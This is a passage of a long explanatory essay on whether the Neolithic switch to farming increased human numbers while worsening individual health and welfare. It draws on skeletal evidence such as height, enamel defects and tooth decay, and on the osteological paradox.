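# Whether Neolithic farming raised human numbers while making individual lives worse

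## The start of farming and the claim that it made life worse

The Neolithic is the period in which the people of a region first lived mainly by farming. It began more than 11,000 years ago in parts of the Middle East and several thousand years later in northern Europe. Before it, all people were foragers, who lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. Our species is about 200,000 years old and got its food mainly by foraging for more than 95% of that time, according to Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*.

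Farmers came to far outnumber the foragers they replaced. Many archaeologists and anthropologists think that early farmers were also shorter and sicker, and worked harder, than the foragers before them. If both are true, a way of life can spread over most of the world while leaving the people who live it worse off. The evidence that lives got worse is more disputed than readers of popular books on the subject would guess.

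### Where and when farming began

Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) distinguish cultivation, domestication and agriculture in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*. Cultivation is preparing soil and tending the plants that grow in it, whether or not those plants are still wild, and people can do it for a very long time before they depend on what they grow. Domestication is lasting genetic change that makes a species under human management depend on people. Agriculture is cultivation on a scale large enough to be a population's main economic activity.

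In 1971, Harlan's *Agricultural origins* proposed that farming had started independently in three areas. Larson and colleagues have since counted at least 11 regions, and Fuller and colleagues think there may have been more than 20. Most of the starts fall into two periods, between about 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago. The dates below come from Fuller and colleagues.

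| Region and main crops | Early evidence of farming | Settled life and reliance on crops |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent (wheat, barley) | Cultivating villages from about 11,500 years ago | Foragers nearly or fully settled by 13,500 years ago |
| Yangtze valley, China (rice) | Early cultivation about 8,000 years ago | Large settlements by the same date, before domesticated rice |
| Northern China (millet) | Clear cultivation by 8,000 years ago | Settled farming villages by 6,500 years ago |
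| Balsas valley, Mexico (maize) | Domesticated maize by 8,700 years ago | Settled villages about 5,000 years after cultivation began |
| Andean slopes of northwestern Peru (mixed crops) | Several crops, some from elsewhere, by 8,000 years ago | Irrigation ditches some 2,000 years later |
| New Guinea (banana, taro, yam) | Cultivation plots 7,000 to 6,400 years ago | Dependence on farming 5,000 to 3,500 years ago |
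| Eastern North America (small-seeded plants) | Domesticated crops by 4,500 to 4,000 years ago | Crops overtook wild nuts only within the last 2,000 years |

When ripe, the ears of wild wheat and barley break apart and scatter their seed. A few plants carry a mutation that keeps the grain on the stalk, which is bad for the plant in the wild but makes it easier to harvest with a sickle. Harvesters bring home slightly more of this grain and sow some of it, unintentionally making the mutation slightly more common. Larson and colleagues report that domestication took about 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice, or 80 to 160 human generations at 25 years each. Some researchers had once estimated that this process could domesticate a wild cereal within 100 to 200 years.

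The clinging grain also added work, because somebody has to thresh and winnow it, whereas wild grain comes loose by itself. Fuller and colleagues call such demands "labor traps", in which each change in the crop raised the yield and added a task. So where farming began, people probably just decided each year whether to sow a bit more, and never weighed foraging against farming as whole ways of life. Foragers who met established farmers later on, however, could see what they would be taking up.

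Farming and sedentism, which means living in one place all or most of the year, have separate histories. In the Fertile Crescent and the Yangtze valley, people settled down before they had domesticated cereals. In Mexico and New Guinea, people cultivated plants for thousands of years before they settled down. Cultivation seems to have started more often among mobile people, as it did there. If settled farmers were sicker than mobile foragers, the cause may be the crops, settling down, or both.

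### From progress to mistake

The phrase "Neolithic revolution" goes back to the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe, who judged the revolution a success in *Man Makes Himself* (1936). The First World War and the Depression had weakened belief in progress, and Childe wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's tastes. He borrowed one from biology, by which a species is doing well if its numbers rise over several generations. By this test the Industrial Revolution was a success, since Britain's population rose sharply after 1750. Childe knew about the slums and the child labour, but he set them aside on the ground that nobody knew how badly most peasants and labourers had lived before.

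Childe thought farming passed the same test. A hunting band can eat only what its territory holds, and past a certain point hunting harder just kills off the game. Farmers with more mouths to feed can sow more land. Children, who are a burden to hunters for years, can weed fields and scare off birds. For evidence he pointed to the villages that appeared rather suddenly along the Nile, the giant stone tombs of Denmark, and Europe's Neolithic skeletons, which are several hundred times as numerous as those from the whole Old Stone Age. Skeleton counts are a rough guide, since they also depend on how people buried their dead and how well the graves lasted. His one claim about how farmers lived was that cereal growers had long spells of leisure between sowing and harvest, but he gave no measurements. The archaeologist Alasdair Whittle has remarked that nothing in the conditions of the time suggested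 such an optimistic view of human development.

Critics first challenged the claim that farming brought more leisure. In 1966 the anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore organised a symposium called "Man the Hunter", where Marshall Sahlins used Lee's fieldwork in the Kalahari desert to present foragers as "the original affluent society". Solway recounts in *The Politics of Egalitarianism* that Sahlins refined the idea for his 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*. He was challenging a professional consensus, and quotes the archaeologist Robert Braidwood, who wrote in 1957 that a person who follows game or moves between berry patches "is really living just like an animal himself".

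Sahlins, in *The Original Affluent Society*, defines affluence as easily satisfying one's material wants. People can do this by producing a lot or by wanting little, and Sahlins thought foragers did it by wanting little. Reports on living foragers suggested that each adult spent three to five hours a day on food work. Farmers with simple tools worked at least as long, so the arrival of farming "probably" meant harder work. Sahlins acknowledged that foraging also brought hardship. Foragers had to keep moving, and people who could not keep up endangered the group, which is how he explains infanticide, the killing of the old and long sexual abstinence among many foraging peoples. He called the small, scattered groups that resulted "the cost of living well". These are serious hardships to treat as secondary, and later readers have complained that his picture is too rosy. Raggio (2021), in *Conjectural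 History and Empirical Data*, hears an echo of Genesis in it.

Studies of living foragers can't settle what happened 10,000 years ago, though, because most foragers today live on land that farmers didn't want, and many have dealt with farmers for centuries. Skeletons offered a more direct test. In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a set of regional studies of bones and teeth from before and after the change to farming. A later review, quoted in Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation*, found that health declined in 19 of 21 societies. The 1984 volume gave the pessimists physical evidence and shaped the field for decades, as *The Precarious State of Subsistence* (Marklein, Torres-Rouff and colleagues, 2019) describes.

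Jared Diamond (1987) presented these findings to a general audience in a three-page magazine essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. He gave three reasons why farming was bad for health: a diet of one or a few starchy crops, the danger of famine when a crop failed, and crowding, which let infections spread. He also argued that farming brought class divisions and heavier burdens on women. The essay quotes Cohen as saying that foragers who turned to farming "traded quality for quantity".

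The best-known version of the claim is now Yuval Noah Harari's. In "History's biggest fraud", a chapter of the bestseller *Sapiens*, he repeats that the average farmer worked harder than the average forager for a worse diet, and adds the conceit that wheat domesticated people. In a 2015 interview with Michigan Public, he said more cautiously that the individual "probably" had a worse life after the change. He also credited the "fraud" line to Diamond, whose 1987 essay uses the phrase "worst mistake" but not the word "fraud".

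### Four separate claims

Diamond's essay makes four separate claims: the population grew, individual lives got worse, farming caused both changes, and people could not go back to foraging.

Childe and Diamond agree that farming raised human numbers, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Diamond estimates that foragers rarely exceeded one person per ten square miles, while farmers averaged about 100 times that density.

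The fall in welfare is harder to establish. Welfare means how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and health, work and freedom are only partial measures of it. A drop in average height may be good evidence of hungrier or sicker childhoods, but it doesn't measure company, safety or grief, among other things. Averages also don't show how welfare differed between people, and Diamond thinks that a small elite gained while most people lost.

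Diamond treats population growth as both a cause and an effect of farming. He writes that the people of Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming because they had to feed their constantly growing numbers. He also writes that farming increased population, because a woman who no longer has to carry her toddler from camp to camp can bear a child every two years instead of every four. These claims could both be true, with growth and farming reinforcing each other, but then it is hard to say how much of the harm came from farming and how much from population pressure that was building anyway. Diamond acknowledges a similar problem with disease, which some archaeologists attribute to crowding rather than agriculture. Settled foragers help separate the effects of crowding from those of agriculture, because they lived in villages but did not farm.

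The claim that people could not go back to foraging is about lock-in, where giving up a practice would leave people worse off than keeping it, even if it was never the better choice. Diamond argues that farming bands outbred their foraging neighbours and then killed them or drove them off. This would stop whole populations from returning to foraging, but a family could still live on wild food for a season. Sahlins notes that the farming neighbours of Kalahari and Tanzanian foragers do this when drought threatens.

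The four claims don't settle whether farming was a mistake. *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016), a post on Freethought Blogs, objects that Diamond never defines "mistake" or says what would make a species successful. The post's full title adds that farming was a mistake "except to the 7 billion people who wouldn't exist without it". Someone who accepts every factual claim in Diamond's essay still has to decide whether those extra lives count in farming's favour.

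### How fitness and welfare come apart

In biology, fitness is the number of surviving offspring a person or practice leaves. Childe treated it as the measure of success. Fitness can rise while welfare falls, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a forager woman bears five children and 40% of them live to adulthood, which gives two survivors, just enough to replace the parents. A farmer, with half the gap between births, bears ten children, but only 25% survive, an average of two and a half. Farmers' children are more likely to die and mothers go through twice as many pregnancies, yet the farming population grows by a quarter every generation. After ten generations it is about nine times its original size, while the forager population has not changed.

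Childe came close to seeing this. He observed that a pair of cod lays six million eggs just to keep their numbers steady, while a human child has a far better chance of survival, and that this chance might serve as a second measure of biological rank. By that measure, the farmers in the example do worse than the foragers. Childe dropped the idea because some lowly organisms also produce few offspring, and he went back to using population size as the measure.

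Biologists who study life histories give a reason to expect such cases. A body divides a limited supply of energy among upkeep, growth, reproduction and defence against disease. Natural selection favours whichever division leaves the most descendants. If farming made frequent births possible, women who put more energy into births and less into their own growth and repair could have left more children while being shorter and more often ill. Lambert (2009) asks in the subtitle of *Health versus fitness* whether the two are competing themes in the origins and spread of agriculture.

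Evolutionary fitness and welfare can rise together, because better-fed mothers often have more children who survive. Population growth is therefore consistent with farming having made individual lives either better or worse.

### What the evidence measures

Each kind of evidence bears on only part of the problem:

- Adult height and defects in tooth enamel record growth in childhood, which both hunger and illness can interrupt.
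- Ancient DNA gives an estimate of how tall people's genes would have made them, which helps to separate ancestry from living conditions. It also shows which genes spread after diets changed.
- Damage to bone, and microbial DNA from bones and teeth, are evidence of infection. Many diseases kill too quickly to mark a skeleton.
- Worn joints and the shape of limb bones reflect physical workload. Time studies of living foragers and farmers measure hours directly, but in the present.
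- The ages of the dead in cemeteries, and the number of dated sites in a region, allow estimates of births and population size.
- Formal models deal with incentives. They can show how people might take up farming, or keep at it, when it leaves them worse off, though not that this is what happened.
- Ethical argument concerns what to make of the result, above all how to weigh more lives against better ones.

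Most of this evidence comes from comparing "farmers" with "foragers", and Marklein and colleagues warn that these labels oversimplify. In data from 185 archaeological sites, farmers had more tooth decay on average, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Some foragers ate plenty of starch, and many early cultivators still lived largely on wild food. The people of eastern North America grew domesticated crops for some two thousand years before they relied on them more than on nuts, so they could be classed as either farmers or foragers.

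## Height, teeth and bone damage before and after farming

The claim that farming made people shorter and sicker rests mainly on skeletons from before and after farming began. Researchers estimate height from the bones and look for skeletal stress markers, traces of illness or hunger in bone or teeth, usually from childhood. They also record bone infection and tooth decay, which can start at any age. In many places early farmers did worse on these measures than the foragers before them, but the gap varies greatly between regions and disappears in some.

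### How researchers measure a skeleton

Few skeletons are complete enough to measure from head to heel, so researchers estimate height from a limb bone. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, used the thigh bone, or the shin bone where the thigh bone had not survived. A regression equation converts the bone's length into the average height of people in a reference population with a bone that long. If each extra centimetre of thigh bone goes with about 2.5 cm of height, a bone 2 cm shorter lowers the estimated height by about 5 cm. Some populations have longer legs for their height than others, so an equation from one can give the wrong heights for another. Stock and colleagues reduced this error by using equations from populations in similar environments.

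Enamel hypoplasias are lines or pits that form in tooth enamel when illness or hunger interrupts its growth. Enamel grows in rings and never repairs itself, so the position of a line shows roughly how old the child was when it formed. Goodman (1989) describes the procedure in *Dental Enamel Hypoplasias in Prehistoric Populations*. A researcher cleans the teeth, looks for pits and bands of thin enamel under a microscope, and measures how far each lies from the base of the crown, to a tenth of a millimetre. The researcher then uses a chart of normal tooth growth to convert each distance to an age, within half a year. Because a knock can damage a single tooth, the researcher also checks for matching defects in other teeth that were growing at the time. The ages are estimates, since the teeth of hungry children may develop late.

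The apparent frequency of these defects depends on which teeth researchers examine. At Dickson Mounds, the Illinois cemetery Diamond used as an example, the upper central incisors had four to five times as many defects as the first molars, which grow at about the same ages. Shimakura (2025), in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, cites a study of people who lived by the middle Euphrates around 2000 BC. Defects appeared on 16.3% of all their teeth but on 54% of their lower canines, so a percentage of teeth can't be compared with a percentage of people.

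Porous cranial lesions are small holes in the skull vault or the roof of the eye sockets. They appear when the marrow expands to make more red blood cells and the outer layer of bone thins. Goodman and Armelagos (1989), in *Infant and Childhood Morbidity and Mortality Risks in Archaeological Populations*, took them as a sign of iron-deficiency anaemia, though Shimakura lists parasites and vitamin deficiencies among other possible causes. Shimakura grades the lesions from 1, for tiny holes, to 3, for large ones that run together. Doctors rarely record the lesions in living patients (*Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers*), so it is hard to say how ill a person with them was.

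Infection can roughen the outer surface of a bone, often the shin. Several common bacteria do this, so the roughness rarely identifies a disease.

Tooth decay begins when bacteria in the mouth turn sugar and starch into acid, which dissolves the enamel. Researchers report either the share of teeth with cavities or the share of people with at least one. The first measure leaves out teeth that fell out because of decay. The second can miss people with cavities when only part of the jaw survives, because, as the anthropologist Andrea Cucina points out in a comment on Marklein and colleagues, half a jaw without cavities doesn't show that the other half had none.

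### Before and after maize at Dickson Mounds

Dickson Mounds holds an estimated 3,000 skeletons or more, from about AD 950 to 1300, and archaeologists have excavated nearly a third of them. During that time, a group of roughly 75 to 125 people who foraged from seasonal camps became maize farmers in larger, more permanent villages. Researchers sorted the dead into three groups by grave goods, body position and grave location. In the table, the enamel figures come from Goodman, who studied adults and adolescents, and the other figures come from Goodman and Armelagos.

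| Skeletons with | Foragers (about AD 950–1100) | People taking up maize (about 1050–1200) | Maize farmers (about 1200–1300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enamel hypoplasia | 45% of 20 | 60% of 45 | 80% of 46 |
| Bone infection | 20.5% of 44 | 48.4% of 93 | 73.3% of 101 |
| Porous cranial lesions | 13.6% of 44 | 31.2% of 93 | 51.5% of 101 |

Only 3 of the 44 foragers had both porous lesions and bone infection, compared with 41 of the 101 maize farmers. Each condition also tended to be more severe in people who had the other. Among children, Goodman reports that porous lesions rose from 16% to 64% and bone infection from 27% to 81%.

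Most of the enamel defects formed between the ages of two and four. Around that age children depend less on their mother's milk and more on other food and their own immune systems, so Goodman suspects that the weaning diet was poor. *Enamel Hypoplasias as Indicators of Stress in Three Prehistoric Populations from Illinois* (Goodman, Armelagos and Rose, 1980) reports no significant difference between males and females.

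People with these defects also died younger. Among those who reached adolescence, people with no enamel defects formed between the ages of three and a half and seven died at 35.8 on average, compared with 31.4 for those with one episode and 25.6 for those with two or more. The early illness may have done lasting damage, or the same people may have been frail or poor all their lives. Goodman leans towards poverty as the explanation, because the gap was widest among the maize farmers, who probably had the largest differences in status.

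Dickson Mounds provides unusually good evidence because it allows a comparison at one site over only about 350 years. But the enamel sample has only 20 foragers, nine of them with defects, so the true rate among foragers could plausibly have been from about 26% to 66%. Even at the low end, many forager children suffered serious illness or hunger. Maize also came with crowding, permanent villages and more contact with outsiders, any of which could have spread disease. Bone and tooth damage clearly became more common, but evidence from the site can't show how much of it was due to maize.

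Goodman notes that 15 of the 19 regional case studies in Cohen and Armelagos's 1984 volume used enamel defects. The later review's tally of 19 declines among 21 societies counts every society equally, regardless of sample size or how much health fell.

Enamel defects in the Nile valley followed a similar course at first. Shimakura cites a study in which 39.5% of 38 foragers had them, compared with about 70% of people when farming began. The rate later fell to around 20% in the Nubian town of Kerma between 2100 and 1500 BC, possibly because trade allowed people to stockpile food. But among farmers in the Hamrin Basin, in what is now Iraq, Shimakura found that the rates of enamel defects and eye-socket lesions stayed at around 70% to 80% until the first century AD, although some of the samples are very small and none come from foragers.

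### Height across regions

Mummert, Esche and colleagues (2011), in *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*, checked whether studies since 1984 supported the earlier picture. Clark (2011), in *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health*, explains that the team used studies of whole skeletons with standard methods, because a person can have perfect teeth and a serious infection elsewhere in the body. Most of the studies found that people became shorter as they relied more on farming, with examples from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas that involved different crops and dates.

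The review is not a fully independent check, since George Armelagos co-wrote it and co-edited the 1984 volume. Its abstract also makes the pattern sound more consistent than it was. A writer in Discover who read the full review noted that the decline in height often reversed for a time. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes some places where people grew slightly taller at first but shorter over the long run, and others where height stayed level or rose.

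*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) gives measurements for 167 prehistoric Europeans. Forager men averaged 168.6 cm and forager women 157.3 cm, while Neolithic men averaged 164.5 cm and women 151.0 cm. After the Neolithic, the averages rose again to 166.2 cm for men and 155.1 cm for women. The paper reports an overall Neolithic drop of about 4 cm, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 7 cm within each group, so many farmers were taller than many foragers. The sample included only 23 foragers, and some of the drop may be genetic, since migrants brought farming to much of Europe.

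Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, also found stunted growth among the first farmers. They studied 407 adults from central and southeastern Europe, where people took about 6,000 years to recover.

Most of these comparisons put each skeleton in a box marked "forager" or "farmer". Stock and colleagues instead arranged 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites by date, and this changes the picture. In most of their seven regions, people had been getting shorter for thousands of years before farming. Average height reached its lowest point between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. A researcher who compares early farmers with foragers from 20,000 years ago will therefore attribute too much of the drop to farming. The regions also differed:

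- In the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, and then stayed much the same height until 3,000 years ago. Women's height was fairly steady throughout.
- In China, height changed little until about 3,000 years ago, when women became shorter.
- In southern Europe, people became shorter between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago. Farming arrived partway through the decline.
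- In South Asia, both sexes became shorter over the last 10,000 years.
- In the Nile valley, there was no clear long-term trend.
- In central Europe, men became taller between about 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. Northern Europeans began to grow taller about 7,000 years ago. Stock and colleagues suspect that milk helped in both regions.

Stock and colleagues describe height in the Levant as stable, but this understates the decline among men. That decline ran through the period in which people in the region settled down and began to cultivate cereals, so either change could have contributed to the later part of it. Earlier studies of the eastern Mediterranean, which Marciniak and colleagues cite, found much larger differences, with early farmers shorter than foragers by about 8 cm among men and 11 cm among women. The results probably differ partly because the studies chose different sites and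 compared the farmers with different foragers. It is still unclear whether farming reduced height in the region where it began earliest.

### Damaged teeth and normal growth at Çatalhöyük

Çatalhöyük, in south-central Turkey, was a farming settlement from about 7100 to 5950 BC. At its peak it had between 3,500 and 8,000 inhabitants, who buried many of their dead under the floors of their houses. *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) draws on 470 complete skeletons and parts of 272 more. The site has no foragers for comparison, but the skeletons show how farmers' bodies changed over nearly 12 centuries in one place.

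Almost everyone at Çatalhöyük had enamel hypoplasia on their permanent canines, a higher rate than among the maize farmers of Dickson Mounds. Yet their children grew much like well-nourished children today, and the adults were of normal height for Neolithic people in Europe and the Near East. Larsen and colleagues conclude that childhood illness was common but that children had enough food to catch up in growth.

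The depth of the defects helps to explain this. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* compares the depth of each defect with that of the normal growth lines on the same teeth. By this measure, the defects at Çatalhöyük were significantly less severe than those of medieval people or of Upper Palaeolithic foragers, who lived before the end of the last ice age. Most also formed over a short time. A count of people with at least one defect does not distinguish a brief fever from a year of hunger, so the high rates among farmers could partly reflect many mild episodes. Researchers have not measured severity in this way at most sites.

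Bone damage at Çatalhöyük also came from violence. Of 93 skulls, 25 had healed fractures, and 12 people had been hit more than once. Many of the wounds match hard clay balls found in the houses, which may have been thrown with slings. Slightly more women than men had such injuries, and some women were injured repeatedly. Injuries were most frequent when the settlement was most crowded, although Larsen and colleagues caution that crowding alone does not explain the pattern.

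### Tooth decay and its exceptions

Tooth decay has long been the standard skeletal sign of farming. In 1979 the anthropologist Christy Turner found that decay affected, on average, about 1.7% of teeth in forager groups and 8.6% in farming groups, and many researchers later used such figures to infer how a group got its food. Marklein and colleagues tested this practice with their data from 60 countries, leaving out fishing peoples and groups that mixed foraging with farming. The table gives averages, with the number of groups in brackets.

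| Measure | Farming groups | Forager groups | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth with decay | 12.3% (104) | 3.3% (53) | Yes |
| People with decay | 41.0% (17) | 14.7% (12) | Yes |
| Tooth sockets with an abscess | 9.3% (26) | 3.0% (10) | No |
| People with an abscess | 37.7% (12) | 37.9% (15) | No |
| Sockets whose tooth fell out in life | 17.8% (31) | 15.2% (10) | No |
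| People who had lost a tooth | 52.5% (13) | 32.2% (17) | Yes |

Marklein and colleagues found that farmers were significantly more likely than foragers to have lost at least one tooth. The article's abstract reports no significant difference in tooth loss, but that result comes from counting sockets rather than people. The difference in abscesses was not significant either, although farmers had three times as many per socket. With only ten forager groups in the comparison, a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

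The abstract also reports an overlap of more than 70% in tooth decay between farmers and foragers. By tooth count, 33 of the 53 forager groups fell within the farmers' range and 85 of the 104 farming groups fell within the foragers' range, or 75% of all groups. When counted by people instead of teeth, the overlap was 17 of 29 groups, or 59%. A range runs from the lowest group to the highest, so a single unusual group can stretch it. The worst forager group had decay on 17.7% of its teeth, far above the forager average.

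Whether a group farmed explained about 14% of the variation in decay between groups when decay was counted by teeth, and 31% when it was counted by people. Marklein and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the categories "farmer" and "forager". In published comments on the article, Pedro Da-Gloria considers it a reasonable amount for something with so many causes, and Alan Goodman says the overlap between farmers and foragers should surprise nobody. The commentators have the stronger argument about averages, since decay was nearly four times as common in farmers' teeth. But a single group's decay rate is poor evidence of whether it farmed.

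Some foragers had severe tooth decay. In a group from Morocco that lived during the last ice age, decay affected 51.2% of teeth and 94.2% of people. No farming group in Marklein and colleagues' data had as high a share of people with decay. Their data end in 2011, before the Moroccan study came out, so foragers and farmers overlap more than they calculated. The early foragers of Lagoa Santa in central Brazil also had more decay than other foragers in a large international database. Clark Larsen, another commentator, thinks relatively few foragers lived where starchy or sugary wild plants were plentiful.

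Tooth decay depends on eating habits as well as the food itself. The Hadza of Tanzania, many of whom still forage, eat throughout the day, which gives bacteria in the mouth a steady supply of food. Hadza women have more decay in villages than in bush camps, as the usual account of farming predicts, but Hadza men have more in bush camps.

Tooth decay does not always indicate poverty either. Cucina found that it increased in one coastal Maya town, and attributed this to honey and other sweet foods from elsewhere rather than to a poorer diet based on maize.

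### Crop, pace, crowding and climate

Climate explains little of the variation in dental disease. Marklein and colleagues compared six measures of dental disease with four climate variables. Of the 24 pairings, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. People in warmer places were more likely to have cavities but less likely to have abscesses. Larsen points out that farming also does well in warm, wet places, so some of the apparent effect of climate may come from diet. Shimakura looked in the Hamrin Basin for effects of the severe drought that struck western Asia around 2200 BC, and found no significant rise in skeletal stress markers.

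The type of crop is a more promising explanation, and for a while the evidence from rice seemed to prove it. Archaeologists have excavated large prehistoric cemeteries in Thailand, such as those at Khok Phanom Di and Ban Chiang. In 2000 the bioarchaeologist Kate Domett and two colleagues reported that tooth decay in Southeast Asia became less common as people grew more rice, whereas in North America it had become more common with maize. This also made chemical sense, because rice seemed to promote decay less than other staples do.

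Domett now says the result no longer holds. Later studies of mainland Southeast Asia found no clear trend, and decay was more common at some late Iron Age sites in northwestern Cambodia. People were eating more rice by then, so earlier villagers may have had good teeth partly because they did not yet depend on it. Coarse, partly husked rice also wears teeth down, which can remove a cavity before it grows. Larsen doubts that anyone knows enough to rank rice as safer for teeth than maize. Decay rates vary widely among maize-eating groups, from about 6% to almost 40% in the part of Mexico where Cucina works.

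Rice may have affected height differently from other crops. In some of the places where farmers did not simply become shorter, people grew rice in flooded fields, according to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*. Paddy fields yield more food but take a lot of work, so they could either help or hinder growth.

Stock and colleagues put more weight on the pace of change. In the Levant and China, people kept hunting and gathering while they slowly domesticated local plants. Wild food could make up for what the crops lacked, and the crops already suited the climate. In northern Europe, however, farmers depended on southwest Asian crops that grew badly there. Slow change may explain why height in China and the Levant stayed fairly stable after farming began.

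The idea is plausible, but two regions are a weak test, and both also had long population continuity. South Asia does not fit the idea easily, because people there became shorter throughout a slow transition. Domesticated rice was present by 9,000 years ago, but people came to depend on farming only after 4,000 years ago. Wild food did not always keep people healthy either. At Badari in Egypt, where people still foraged or had only begun to farm, 79.6% of 54 people had porous lesions in the skull vault. The rate among farmers in the Hamrin Basin at about the same time was 25%, but that sample was small and included only children.

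Crowding is the hardest factor to separate from farming, because dense populations usually needed crops. Çatalhöyük gives a partial test, since its population rose and then fell while people continued to farm. Bone infection affected 33% of people in the early period, 26% when the settlement was at its largest, and 19% after it shrank. The drop after the settlement shrank fits the idea that crowding spread disease, but the drop while it grew goes against it. Larsen and colleagues explain the high early rate by the animal pens and rubbish heaps close to the houses, and analysis of the floors and walls found traces of human and animal dung. If they are right, sanitation mattered at least as much as the number of people.

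Settling in one place could also have harmed people who hardly farmed. Some ancient societies on the coasts of North America may have lived mainly on seafood and used crops only as a supplement. Amanda Mummert told Clark that settling down, not necessarily farming, could have made people shorter in such cases.

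## Whether damaged skeletons mean worse health

Early farmers may have left more damaged bones and teeth because they were ill more often, or because they survived illnesses that killed foragers. Bone reacts slowly, so a person who dies within days of falling ill leaves a skeleton with no sign of the illness. A healthier population can therefore leave skeletons with more visible damage, a problem called the osteological paradox. Wood, Milner and colleagues (1992) raised it in *The Osteological Paradox* as an objection to the usual way of inferring prehistoric health from skeletons.

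### How the healthier group can look sicker

Archaeologists never see the living population. A child who died at ten was probably frailer than the ten-year-olds who survived. Demographers call this selective mortality. Frailty means a person's risk of dying compared with others of the same age. Some causes of frailty, such as poverty, may be visible in a grave, but others, such as a weak immune system, usually leave no trace. Population growth, decline and immigration also change the mix of ages in a cemetery, even if nobody's health changes.

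Suppose that two groups have 1,000 children each, and that a serious illness strikes 500 children in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children who fall ill | 500 | 500 |
| Die before their bones react | 400 | 100 |
| Survive with lesions | 100 | 400 |
| Never fall ill | 500 | 500 |
| Grow up | 600 | 900 |
| Share of adults with lesions | 17% | 44% |

An archaeologist who compared only the adult skeletons would think that group B had harder childhoods, even though group A lost four times as many children. Counting the children's graves may not reveal the mistake, because small bones often decay and the number of child graves also depends on how many children were born.

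There is some direct evidence that lesions take time to form. *Frailty or resilience?* (Yaussy, Marklein and colleagues, 2024) describes work by O'Donnell and colleagues on autopsies and medical histories from New Mexico, in which young people who had been ill for more than a month before they died were more likely to have porous cranial lesions. Henry Harpending, who co-wrote the 1992 article, had also pointed to a living population, the !Kung of the Kalahari. Children whose families had settled down often looked less healthy than children in mobile camps, but were more likely to survive.

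Lesions can also become more common because people live longer. *Reconciling “Stress” and “Health” in Physical Anthropology* (Reitsema and McIlvaine, 2014) discusses Sharon DeWitte's research on medieval London, where skeletons from after the Black Death had more bone-surface lesions than earlier ones. More of the later people had reached old age, so they had more years to develop lesions. DeWitte found that the plague had killed the frailest people and left a healthier population behind, despite the increase in lesions.

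### Why age at death depends on births

The average age of the dead in a cemetery equals life expectancy only if the number of births stays the same from year to year and nobody moves in or out.

Suppose 40% of people die at age 2 and the other 60% at 50. Life expectancy at birth is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 50, or 30.8 years. Now suppose women begin to have more children, so that births grow by 1% a year, while everyone's chances of survival stay the same. The people who die at 50 this year were born 48 years before the children who die at 2. Annual births grew by a factor of 1.01⁴⁸, or 1.61, over those 48 years. For every 40 children who die, 37 adults now die instead of 60, so the mean age at death drops to 25.1.

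| Growth per year | Years to double | Adult deaths per 40 child deaths | Mean age at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 | 30.8 |
| 0.1% | about 690 | 57 | 30.2 |
| 1% | about 70 | 37 | 25.1 |
| 2% | about 35 | 23 | 19.6 |

Life expectancy is 30.8 years in every row. Mean age at death can even fall while people live longer. If only 30% of children die at 2, life expectancy rises to 35.6 years, but with births growing by 1% a year, the mean age at death is 30.4, slightly lower than in the original population. Demographers therefore treat the ages at death in a cemetery as evidence about births at least as much as about deaths.

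### Cohen's reply

Mark Cohen, who co-edited the 1984 volume on the origins of agriculture, published a comment alongside the 1992 article and later wrote a longer rebuttal. He accepted that population growth lowers the mean age at death, but argued that the effect would be visible only if growth changed five to ten times as much as any plausible estimate for early farmers.

The figures above support him over the long run, since growth of 0.1% a year lowers the mean by only about half a year. Growth of 1% a year could not have lasted, because over 2,000 years it would multiply a population by more than 400 million. A village could still have grown that fast for a century and then shrunk, and its cemetery might cover just that century. So growth may well distort the mean at a single site, but it poorly explains a pattern found on several continents.

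Cohen's main argument was that many kinds of evidence agree. In most of the comparisons he knew of, farmers did worse than earlier foragers on most of the usual skeletal markers, although signs of workload were mixed. He wrote that selective mortality could distort any one comparison, but that over many comparisons the dead should still roughly reflect the living. He added that foragers studied in modern times generally ate better and had fewer infections than farmers, which should have made them more likely than farmers to survive a new illness. He thought the !Kung were a bad counterexample because the Kalahari is poor in food and cattle ranches have taken much of the best land.

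This is a good answer to the suggestion that the pattern is an accident of sampling. It is less convincing against the possibility that farmers' children survived illness more often. Enamel defects, porous lesions and bone infection appear only in people who live long enough to develop them, so better survival would make all three more common. Survival could also distort comparisons of height. If short, sickly children died more often among foragers, the foragers who grew up would be taller on average, though Cohen replied that this would matter much only if small people accounted for a large share of all deaths.

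Evidence that does not depend on survival is more useful here. Cohen noted that mummies and preserved faeces show more intestinal parasites in larger and more settled groups. People shed parasite eggs while they are alive, so these finds largely avoid the bias of cemeteries. But they come from far fewer places than skeletons do, and they are better evidence about the effects of crowding and settled living than about those of crops.

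His reply therefore shifts the burden of proof but doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who thinks better survival explains the skeletons has to suppose that farming improved children's chances of surviving illness in many separate regions. That is possible, since farming populations did grow, and fewer child deaths could be one reason.

### Testing whether a lesion goes with early death

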